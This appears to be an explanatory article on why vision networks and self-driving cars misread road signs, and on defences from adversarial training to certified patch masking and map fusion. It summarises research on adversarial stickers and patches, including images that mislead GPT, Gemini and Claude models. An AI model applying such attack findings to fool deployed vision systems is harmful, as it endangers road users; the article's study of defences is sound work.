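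*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether surface texture was such a shortcut for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program gave the object in one photograph the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. Ten volunteers saw each of 1,280 such pictures for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17 and 43 per cent for three other networks.

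Texture alone is enough to do fairly well on ImageNet. One network saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, yet its five best guesses included the correct label for 70 per cent of the test photographs. The researchers then repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects. When the same network was trained and tested on these pictures, its score fell to 10 per cent, while ResNet-50 reached 79 per cent. In the cat-and-elephant test, this version of ResNet-50 chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, so its earlier reliance on texture came from the training pictures, not its design.

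If sign recognition worked the same way, snow or graffiti on a stop sign's face would cause errors even when the octagonal outline was intact. A red and white surface of the wrong shape might also pass for a stop sign.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the result. In the original pictures, the false texture also filled the background, so there was more of it than of the shape. The volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them.

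| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when images lacked fine texture, but nearly three quarters when they were cut into small squares and shuffled. The researchers conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel. Some of the loss from shuffling may instead come from the straight edges it creates, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

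Networks' reliance on local shape explains misread road signs better than reliance on texture does, because digits and letters are local shapes. It would explain why two Teslas misread a sign after McAfee added a strip of tape, even though the tape left nearly all of the sign untouched.

The original test's scoring is also open to criticism. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The test also partly measured how recognisable each clue was. When the researchers let networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in only 4 per cent of the old test pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. Volunteers also had trouble with the textures, and their answers scored 0.29 on a scale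 where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the false texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Some features predict the label well but are so faint that a tiny change reverses them. Suppose a picture is made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier. In pictures of stop signs, each number differs by 0.01 from its usual value, up or down according to a fixed pattern, and in pictures of speed limit signs the differences are reversed. Random variation of about 0.1 hides this difference in any single number. Averaging over all 3,072 numbers shrinks the random part to about 0.002, so the pattern separates the two signs almost perfectly.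 An attacker who shifts each number by 0.02 turns one pattern into the other, and a person would hardly notice.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real collections of pictures are full of such patterns, which they call non-robust features. They define a feature *f* as a function that assigns a number to each picture *x*, whose label *y* is either +1 or −1. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker adds the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

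To show that networks can learn from non-robust features alone, researchers slightly altered each picture in a training set until an ordinary network mislabelled it, then gave the picture that wrong label. For instance, they labelled a picture "cat" although people still saw a dog. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
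|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for the whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training images is labelled "cat", a network that learned from what people see would label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network could score 43.7 per cent only by learning the faint patterns that the alteration had added.

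This would also explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn some of the same patterns, so an alteration that reverses those patterns should fool both. In the experiments, transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

For signs, the theory predicts that stickers designed to fool one network will often fool others. They did so to some extent on research models, but rarely on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested. The production-car result is only weak evidence against the theory, because those stickers were large and plainly visible, and a car that keeps detected signs in memory can resist an attack that fools its detector.

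Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite experiments by Preetum Nakkiran, who made alterations that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could not learn to label normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. A sticker that exploits a blind spot would work on the model it was designed on but probably on no other, which may be why so many attacks failed on the cars. Another critic, Gabriel Goh, found that some visible features had leaked into the randomly labelled pictures. The leak explains only a little of the accuracy there, and it is unlikely to explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong label.

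### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

Photographers usually take pictures of a bus from the front or the side, with its wheels on the ground. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well a network trained on such photographs labels the same objects in other positions. They used detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83 per cent of the pictures made from ordinary viewpoints. When a program turned and moved the objects at random, its median accuracy across the objects was only 3.09 per cent.

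When the network labelled an object correctly, turning the object by 8 to 10 degrees or changing its apparent size by about 5 per cent was typically enough to cause an error. Two other classifiers also misread more than 99 per cent of the positions that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, and the detector YOLO v3 misread 75.5 per cent of those it was tested on.

Adding pictures of objects in the difficult positions, such as upside down, to the training set helped only with those objects. One classifier's error rate on them fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent, but the rate was still 89.2 per cent for other objects of the same types, such as a different fire engine.

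This explanation matters less for signs than for vehicles, because road signs nearly always stand upright and face the traffic, both in training photographs and on the road. In the RP2 laboratory tests, small classifiers reliably read unaltered stop signs from up to 60 degrees to the side. The explanation is more relevant to a knocked-over sign or a lorry lying across the road.

The 3.09 per cent figure also overstates the problem for driving, because the random positions include many that a car's camera would almost never capture, such as a bus from directly below. In some, the object was so near or far that a person might also struggle to recognise it. Alcorn and colleagues consider labelling an object in any arbitrary position a poorly defined task.

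### Why rare scenes remain difficult

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training images and the images it receives in use, makes all of these weaknesses easier to understand. In the usual mathematical form, the probability of each kind of picture changes but the correct label for a given picture does not. For example, a snow-covered stop sign is still a stop sign, but it is much more common in a northern winter than in a collection of photographs from California.

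Training favours common scenes because it minimises the average loss. Suppose a training set has 100,000 pictures of stop signs, 100 of them with snow on the sign, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for clean signs and 0.1 for snowy ones. Raising the probability for snowy signs to 0.9 would lower the average loss by 0.0022. Raising it for clean signs from 0.99 to 0.993 would lower the loss by 0.0030, even though the network already classified those signs correctly. A network that misread every snowy sign but no clean ones would still score 99.9 per cent on a test set with the same mixture, so the fault would be easy to miss.

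Rare cases also add up. If there are a thousand kinds of oddity and each affects one sign in a million, then one sign in a thousand is odd in some way. Engineers can collect more pictures of any oddity they know about, but not of those nobody has thought of.

The experiments on covered signs fit this account, since networks trained on photographs of real covered signs made far fewer errors. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with distortions very unlikely to appear in any training set. They rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures, cut them into bent vertical lines or covered them with stray image patches. One large network labelled 99.8 per cent of the clean photographs correctly but only 51.2 per cent of those cut into vertical lines. After training on that distortion, it scored 93.6 per cent. The pictures therefore still contained the information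 needed to recognise the objects, and the network had failed because the distortion was new to it.

Distribution shift can be used to explain almost any error after the fact, because someone can always describe the scene as unusual. To test the explanation, researchers need an independent measure of how unusual a picture is. Li and colleagues provide one by comparing their distorted pictures with a large training collection, but researchers cannot make this comparison for production cars without the manufacturer's data. Distribution shift also does not show which feature the network relied on, so it complements the other explanations.

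### What larger models have changed

Many newer models rely more on shape than older ones did. In the shuffling test, CLIP came closest to people under every condition, and an old design did far better with modern training than with basic training. The type of training matters as well as scale. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks trained on a small collection of images still relied mostly on texture, while training with text moved them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift after training on pictures that imitate how children's eyesight develops.

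The best models have caught up with people on corrupted pictures. Recent models score highly on an older test that added noise, blur, snow and fog to photographs. Li and colleagues note that these scores may be a poor measure of how the models cope with anything new, because training collections gathered from the web already contain many such pictures.

Their own distortions avoid this problem. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, which included pictures covered with geometric shapes. But the models didn't make the same mistakes as people. Agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures. Many models did much worse than the best, and the test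 used still pictures in 16 broad categories, so it doesn't show that a car can read a sign in fog.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that adversarially altered images still make recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models describe a different object from the one people see. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports some success in making such models more resistant to changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

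Training a model to handle corrupted pictures better may not protect it from calculated changes. As in the linear example, a calculated change has far more effect than random noise of the same size, so a model could tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a much fainter calculated change. Relying on shape doesn't guarantee protection either, since an attacker can alter edges as well as surfaces.

### Are people immune?

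People also make mistakes with adversarial pictures, especially when they have very little time. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs until ten networks gave a chosen wrong label. They first blurred the networks' input the way the eye blurs the edge of its view. Each pixel value changed by up to 32 of 255 steps, a visible change that did not hide the object. The 38 volunteers saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

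Volunteers made more errors with the altered pictures than with pictures that had the same alteration added upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports a difference of roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. Poor picture quality cannot explain all of the errors, because volunteers who had to call an aeroplane either a cat or a dog chose the animal that the alteration was designed to suggest more than half the time.

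Elsayed and colleagues found that their alterations generally did not change what people saw when viewing time was unlimited. In a later test of this kind, 50 people confused cats and dogs in 13.5 per cent of altered pictures and 8.9 per cent of control pictures, but the difference may have arisen simply because the alterations covered useful details.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether alterations designed to fool networks also influence people slightly. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to make networks see a cat, and the other to make them see something else. Even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 of 255 steps, and with no time limit, people chose the cat version in 52 per cent of trials. A network that had not been used to design the alterations chose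 it in 85.3 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the effect on the network was about 18 times as large as the effect on people.

The question had no sensible answer, so even a faint influence could affect the choice. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps. So the result gives no reason to think that such a change would make a driver misread a stop sign. It suggests that people and networks are both somewhat sensitive to the same faint patterns, but that people give them far less weight.

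Other researchers disagree about how much human vision and vision networks have in common. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often predict which label a network would give to a strange picture, including one that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial clues. When its experiments controlled for these clues, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance.

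Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people resist these changes better. Human vision learns from a moving, three-dimensional world instead of from photographs, and it serves many purposes besides naming objects. The brain also has many feedback connections, which help people fill in the hidden parts of objects. Networks with some of these properties have resisted attacks better in experiments, but nobody knows how much each property contributes to human vision.

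### A sticker, a leaf, glare and a look-alike

The fragile patterns and blind spots described above best explain why a calculated sticker works, because its exact design matters so much. Randomly placed stickers did not fool McAfee's classifier. A network's reliance on local shape better explains why the strip of tape works.

A leaf over the letters of a stop sign also removes local shape, and distribution shift explains why the network has not learned to manage without it. Leaves that a program placed in the worst position look natural, but searching for that position is the same kind of attack as calculating a sticker.

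When strong glare saturates the sensor, the sign is missing from the picture, so none of these explanations is needed. A person looking at the same picture could not read the sign either. In milder glare, when the sign is faint but still visible, the network may fail because it was trained on too few similar pictures.

Errors involving look-alikes have at least two causes. If almost every amber disc above the road in the training pictures was a traffic light, colour and roundness were a good shortcut for recognising one, and the moon is a rare case where that shortcut fails. With the stop sign on the billboard and the traffic lights on the truck, the error came after detection.

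No published experiment appears to have tested any of these explanations on a production car. The attacks and road tests recorded what cars did, but the cars' displays do not show which features the networks used. Outsiders could drive a car around a closed track past a blank red octagon, a red square with "STOP" on it and a normal stop sign, and compare what it displays. This would show whether that car relied more on the outline or the letters. Distribution shift is harder to test from outside, because only the manufacturer knows how many snowy signs, setting suns and low yellow moons were in the training pictures.

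## What reduces these failures?

The largest gain so far came from training an ordinary network on photographs of real covered signs, after which it read 99 per cent of such signs correctly. But training helps mainly with problems developers already know about, so they also check the network's answer against other evidence, such as a map, earlier frames or the same picture with parts hidden.

### Training on bad weather

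Photographs of signs in heavy rain or snow are scarce, so developers often use an image generator to add weather to pictures taken in clear conditions. This can improve detection of one kind of object and worsen detection of another, so a team that tests only signs can miss the harm. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), generated pictures raised a detector's score for traffic signs in rain from 0.057 to 0.076, where 1 is perfect, but lowered its score for pedestrians in rain from 0.151 to 0.102. The pedestrian score also fell in clear weather, fog, snow and darkness.

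*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing the simulated weather added to pictures of signs. One method added random rain to each picture. Another used ten steps of calculation to find the rain that raised the network's loss the most. The table shows how many signs a small network then read correctly in the heaviest simulated rain.

| Training pictures | Correct in the heaviest rain |
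|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | 57.9% |
| Clear pictures and faint adversarial changes | 54.0% |
| Clear pictures and random mild rain | 66.1% |
| Clear pictures and the worst mild rain | 70.2% |
| Clear pictures and the worst heavy rain | 62.8% |

Training on mild rain worked better even for heavy rain, perhaps because very heavy rain leaves too little of the sign to learn from. Searching for the worst snow to train on brought no benefit. In the heaviest snow, training on random snow scored 76.1 per cent and training on the worst snow scored 75.8, and random snow takes less computation. The test pictures also used artificial rain and snow, so the gains on real roads may be smaller.

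### Training against the worst case

Searching for the worst rain is a form of adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are, while adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the problem in this form:

minimise over θ: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

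Here θ stands for the weights of the network *f*, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *J* is the loss, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each picture, the program first searches for the change δ that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computing as ordinary training.

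Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on an ordinary picture but 0.05 after the worst change, for losses of 0.01 and 3.0. A second network gives it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for losses of 0.11 and 0.51. Ordinary training would favor the first network because its loss on the ordinary picture is lower. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst change, so it would favor the second, even though that network is less sure of ordinary pictures.

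This preference makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on general photographs. Where he had figures for both versions of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the test. A carmaker that used it would be accepting lower accuracy on every drive in exchange for protection against a rare attack.

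The training also protects only against changes like those in Δ. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports that training against faint changes to every pixel did little against stickers. Training with adversarial rectangles pasted over part of the picture worked much better, and the network remained highly robust when a patch covered 20 per cent of the image. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), Rao, Stutz and Schiele also let the attacker choose where to put the patch. Training on these patches made a classifier of German signs more robust without reducing its accuracy.

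Irshad and colleagues got similar results with simulated rust and fading. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the most misleading damage from 4.6 to 50.7 per cent in one dataset and from 1.3 to 36.4 per cent in the other, though the trained networks still misread about half or more of these signs. Accuracy on clean signs did not fall, so the trade-off that Bunzel measured may be milder for stickers and damage, which leave part of the sign intact.

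### A guarantee for small stickers

Unlike adversarial training, a certified defence offers proof that new attacks of a certain kind will fail on certain pictures. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes the best-known example for stickers, which works with any classifier and hides parts of the picture in turn.

Suppose a picture of a 30 sign is a strip of nine pixels, and an attacker can put a patch over any two neighbouring pixels. The defence uses four masks: A hides pixels 1 to 3, B hides 3 to 5, C hides 5 to 7 and D hides 7 to 9. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one mask hides all of it. Here the patch covers pixels 2 and 3 and makes the classifier output 80.

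| Round | Masks | Is any of the patch visible? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No | 30 |
| 1 | B | Yes | 80 |
| 1 | C | Yes | 80 |
| 1 | D | Yes | 80 |
| 2 | A and B | No | 30 |
| 2 | A and C | No | 30 |
| 2 | A and D | No | 30 |

If all four answers in the first round were the same, the program would accept that answer. Here the answer with mask A differs from the majority, so the program keeps A in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. The answer stays at 30 each time, so the program accepts 30, although three of the four first-round answers were 80.

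A wrong minority answer fails this test. Suppose the patch had changed the answer to 80 under mask C only. Adding mask A would hide the patch and change the answer back to 30, so the program would reject the 80 and return the majority answer.

The guarantee holds if the classifier reads the unaltered picture correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, ten combinations here. The classifier then always gives the right answer when a mask hides the patch, and that answer stays the same when a second mask is added in the second round. Any wrong answer changes when a second mask hides the patch. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the defended system labels correctly.

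For a patch *p* pixels wide and masks spaced *s* pixels apart, each mask must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide, or 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 in the example. Fewer masks take less computing time, but each must be wider and hides more of the sign.

On ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser reached 83.9 per cent clean accuracy and 62.1 per cent certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported 84.5 and 75.5 per cent with a single round of masks, which is much faster. Every possible patch is hidden by exactly six masks, and if the answers differ, the program returns the label that appears exactly six times. This rule seems to leave a gap, because an attacker might make exactly six of the answers from the other masks agree on a wrong label. CertMask's higher certified accuracy may therefore not represent the same protection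 as PatchCleanser's.

Road signs are harder to certify because a mask in the middle can hide the digits. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. With one ordinary network, a single central mask raised the error rate to between 50 and 59 per cent, and none of the 651 speed limit pictures could be certified. The team then trained networks on pictures masked in two places. The table gives the results for the better network, a ResNet-50.

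| | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The defence made results slightly worse with ordinary training but improved them with the new training, although clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. All the patches were digital. The attacks in the last two rows targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who knew about the defence might cause more errors on the pictures without a guarantee.

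The defence requires a lot of computing. It needs between 36 and 666 classifications per picture, so one sign in view at 30 frames a second requires between 1,080 and about 20,000 classifications a second. The guarantee also covers only one small patch, which would be about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm sign that fills the picture. McAfee's strip of tape would fit inside that patch, but the several stickers of the RP2 attack would not, and neither would a leaf covering a tenth of the sign.

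A car also can't use this certificate on the road, because checking it requires the correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that if the check uses the network's own answer instead, it can never certify a picture whose label a patch has already changed. Their method uses up to four masks at once and certified 35.1 per cent of such pictures from ImageNet when the patch covered about 0.5 per cent of the image.

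All these methods work only after a detector has found the sign. Other programs protect the detector by searching the whole picture for suspicious patches and removing them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against patches that hide people, not signs. The best one raised the average detection score from 31 to 77 out of 100 and took 71 milliseconds per picture, or about two camera frames. Another did almost as well but took around 30 seconds. Attackers who designed their patches with the defence in mind got past many of the programs.

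### Checks across frames, maps and sensors

Suppose the software misreads a sign in 20 per cent of frames and takes a majority vote over five. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five frames are always right or wrong together, the vote is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. Voting therefore removes brief misreadings but does little about a sticker or a leaf, which looks much the same in every frame. Voting also delays the answer by about a sixth of a second.

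An attack can work without affecting every frame. In the simulated drives of *AD²* (2026), disturbing the camera's signal in only some frames made the driving significantly worse. A car with spatial memorization also keeps a false sign in memory once it has accepted one.

A map can supply the speed limit when a lorry hides the sign, but it may be out of date, and it rarely includes the temporary signs at roadworks. *Intelligent Speed Assistance*, a guide updated in July 2026, explains that the car has to determine which source is current.

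One way to decide is to multiply the camera's probability for each speed limit by the map's, then rescale the results so they add up to one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Possible limit | Camera | Map | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on a 35 mph sign | 35 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | 85 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Temporary 50 km/h sign on a 100 km/h road | 50 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
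| | 100 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Checking the camera's reading against the speed limit stored in a map can correct the error caused by a taped sign, but it can also override a temporary sign that the camera has read correctly. The software should give the map less weight when the camera detects cones or when the map is several years old. Always choosing the lower limit would work in both situations, but on a motorway it would also make the car slow down for a sign meant for the exit.

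Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists such exit signs among the causes of error, along with signs attached to other vehicles and numbers on other kinds of sign. A 2026 Kia manual also lists new roads, roadworks and navigation updates that run during a drive. Combining the camera with navigation data therefore removes some errors but introduces others.

Combining cameras with maps still seems worthwhile. TomTom's *Whitepaper ADAS Map Speed Limits* reports that when Euro NCAP tested 56 cars in 2019, camera-based systems averaged 2.4 out of 3 points for speed assistance, while one system that combined a camera and a map scored all 3. However, TomTom sells such maps, and one perfect score is weak evidence.

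Lidar can check whether there is a solid plate of the right size where the camera detects a sign. This catches false detections caused by the moon or by a sign projected onto a wall. It doesn't help when someone puts a sticker on a real sign, because the plate is still there.

### Limits that do not exist

A plausibility filter rejects any reading that isn't on a list of the country's speed limits. It needs almost no computation and no new training. A list of British limits would have blocked the non-existent limits in Thatcham's tests. The car would then have to keep the previous limit, use the one on its map or show that the limit is unknown.

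The filter misses a misreading when the wrong limit is also a real one. In one attack by Saxena and colleagues, a patch turned a 100 km/h sign into a 120, and both limits exist in Germany. The 85 mph reading in McAfee's test would pass a nationwide American list, because one toll road in Texas has that limit. A separate list for each type of road would catch that error, but the filter would then depend on the map to know the type of road.

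A filter that is too strict rejects correct readings. When a car crosses from Northern Ireland into the Republic, speed limits change from miles to kilometres per hour, and a limit of 100 goes from impossible to ordinary. If the car updates its list of valid limits too late, it will discard a sign that it has read correctly.

### Searching for failures before release

Simulators let developers repeat one approach to a stop sign thousands of times while changing the sun, the rain or the position of a parked van. No one is at risk, and the developers know the correct answer in every frame. But a simulation only approximates real conditions, and somebody has to think of a scene before the simulator can produce it.

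*TigAug* starts from real photographs of traffic lights instead. It changes the weather, the camera's properties or the light itself, then checks the detector's answer against a rule for how that change should affect the correct answer. For instance, a red light should still be identified as red after rain is added to the picture. If the detector's answer breaks the rule, the program has found an error without anyone labeling the new picture. Developers can then retrain the detector on altered pictures.

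Test drives can reveal situations that nobody imagined, but rare errors take a long time to appear. If an error occurs on average once in *m* miles, the chance of driving *n* miles without encountering it is *e* to the power of −*n*/*m*. Waymo's cars are known to have entered closed freeway lanes about once every 2.6 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile test would have had only a 4 per cent chance of producing one such error. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error is rarer than one in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about 3 million miles without making it.

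Customers' cars together cover long distances quickly. A company can run new software in them without letting it control the car, and save video whenever the software would have acted differently from the driver. This method doesn't catch a missed sign if the driver missed it too. Once the software controls the cars, the company can still use them to find errors, but only after the errors have happened in traffic.

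ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) gives developers a framework for this search. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light. BSI, the British standards body, contrasts it with ISO 26262, a series of standards for system failures.

The ISO standard distinguishes failures caused by an insufficient specification, as when nobody has defined what a car should do about traffic lights on the back of a truck, from failures caused by poor performance, as when a detector cannot find a sign in glare. Developers must evaluate the remaining risk and decide whether it is low enough for release. The standard's table of contents also lists observation after release and a process for resolving new problems.

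Following ISO's standard does not guarantee that a car reads signs well, because it offers guidance and a way to argue for safety but does not require a particular accuracy. It also excludes deliberate abuse of a feature, and stickers on signs fall mainly under separate cybersecurity standards. A second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to a listing for the standard.

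### Changing the road

Road agencies can cut back branches, replace faded signs and put a second sign on the other side of the road. If a car misses each sign 10 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it misses both only 1 per cent of the time. The second sign helps much more against parked lorries, which rarely hide both signs, than against low sun, which can make both hard to see.

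Repeating the limit within a 30 zone would also help a car that has wrongly gone back to 50, and a driver who missed the first sign. But Kia lists signs installed close together as another cause of error. These changes help every make of car, including old ones, but the public pays for them, and they take years to make across a whole road network.

*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) combines adversarial training with a search for sign designs that are harder to attack with stickers. A new design would have to remain familiar to drivers, and old and new signs would stand side by side for years. Stickers have rarely fooled production cars, so it is hard to justify replacing a country's signs solely to make these attacks harder.

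### Which remedy for which error?

| Error | Most useful remedies | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| False detection | Growth across frames, map, lidar | Pictures of signs on fixed objects |
| Missed detection | Training on covered signs and bad weather, map, a second sign | Saturated pictures, temporary signs that are hidden |
| Misclassification | Training, masks, map, list of real limits | Confusion between two plausible limits, large stickers |
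| Misapplied sign | A rule for each situation, better maps, clearer signs | Situations for which nobody wrote a rule |

Misapplied signs have the weakest remedy, because most of the methods above only make the car's reading of a sign more reliable. A vote over five frames would confirm the 30 that the Tesla recognised in Brussels, and a certified defence would guarantee that reading, but the car could still display 50. A map helps if it records where the zone ends, but an outdated map may have caused the error.

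Engineers have to write separate rules for bicycle streets, school hours, closed lanes and police officers. Vision-language models might reduce this work if they can apply general knowledge about roads to signs they have no specific rule for.

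## Do models that can describe a scene make fewer of these mistakes?

A vision-language model can describe the traffic lights ahead as cargo on a truck, which a sign classifier cannot do. This should help with misapplied signs, but there is little evidence yet that it does on the road. In a 2025 test, one such model answered questions about traffic scenes just as accurately when the picture was completely black.

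### What a model gains by answering in text

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model converts the picture into numbers that it can process together with the words of a question, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, a paper from Waymo, give the probability of an answer as a product:

P(*O* | *T*, *V*) = P(*o*₁ | *T*, *V*) × P(*o*₂ | *o*₁, *T*, *V*) × P(*o*₃ | *o*₁, *o*₂, *T*, *V*) × …

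Here *V* is the picture or video, *T* is the question and any other text, and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer *O*. Each token depends on the picture, the question and the tokens already written.

The text given to a model can include facts that are not in the picture. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* includes a slide from a talk by Vanhoucke in which someone tells a model that it is Wednesday at 4 pm and asks whether they can park. The model answers that they can, for up to an hour. A car also needs to combine the time with what it sees to obey a school-zone limit only during school hours.

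The formula also shows a risk. If a question about fog is enough to make "slow down" a very likely answer, the picture hardly affects the response. The answer will often be right, and it will read as if the model had examined the road.

### From EMMA to Waymo's taxis

EMMA is a version of Google's Gemini model that Waymo's researchers trained further on driving data. It receives pictures from cameras around the car and text giving a command, such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. It answers with a path, also written as text. In one example, the answer for a car moving at about 4 m a second begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01", which puts the car 0.83 m ahead after a fifth of a second and 1.72 m ahead after two fifths, with almost no movement to the side. Twenty-five such points cover five seconds.

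EMMA can also write out its reasons. It describes the scene, lists the important objects with their positions, describes what each one is doing and picks one of 12 driving decisions, such as braking and then keeping a low speed. Training it to do this improved the paths it planned. But the paths were about equally good whether the model wrote them before or after the reasons, so the written reasons may not determine the path. Hwang and colleagues also warn that nothing guarantees the model's outputs will agree.

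EMMA was a research prototype, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. It could process at most four frames at a time and could not use lidar or radar. In one example it missed a lane merge further down the road, possibly because the painted arrow had worn away.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the different design that Waymo uses in its taxis. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. A slower vision-language model, trained with the help of Gemini, handles unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside an empty lane, the fast component finds room to drive past, but the slower one can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. A separate program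 then checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws.

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gave interpreting a police officer's hand signals as an example use of its vision-language model. In November, the company recalled its software because taxis that had stopped for an officer's signal did not always stay stopped. The public accounts don't establish whether the model misread the signal or the rest of the system gave the model's output too little weight. In either case, adding the model was not enough to prevent the error.

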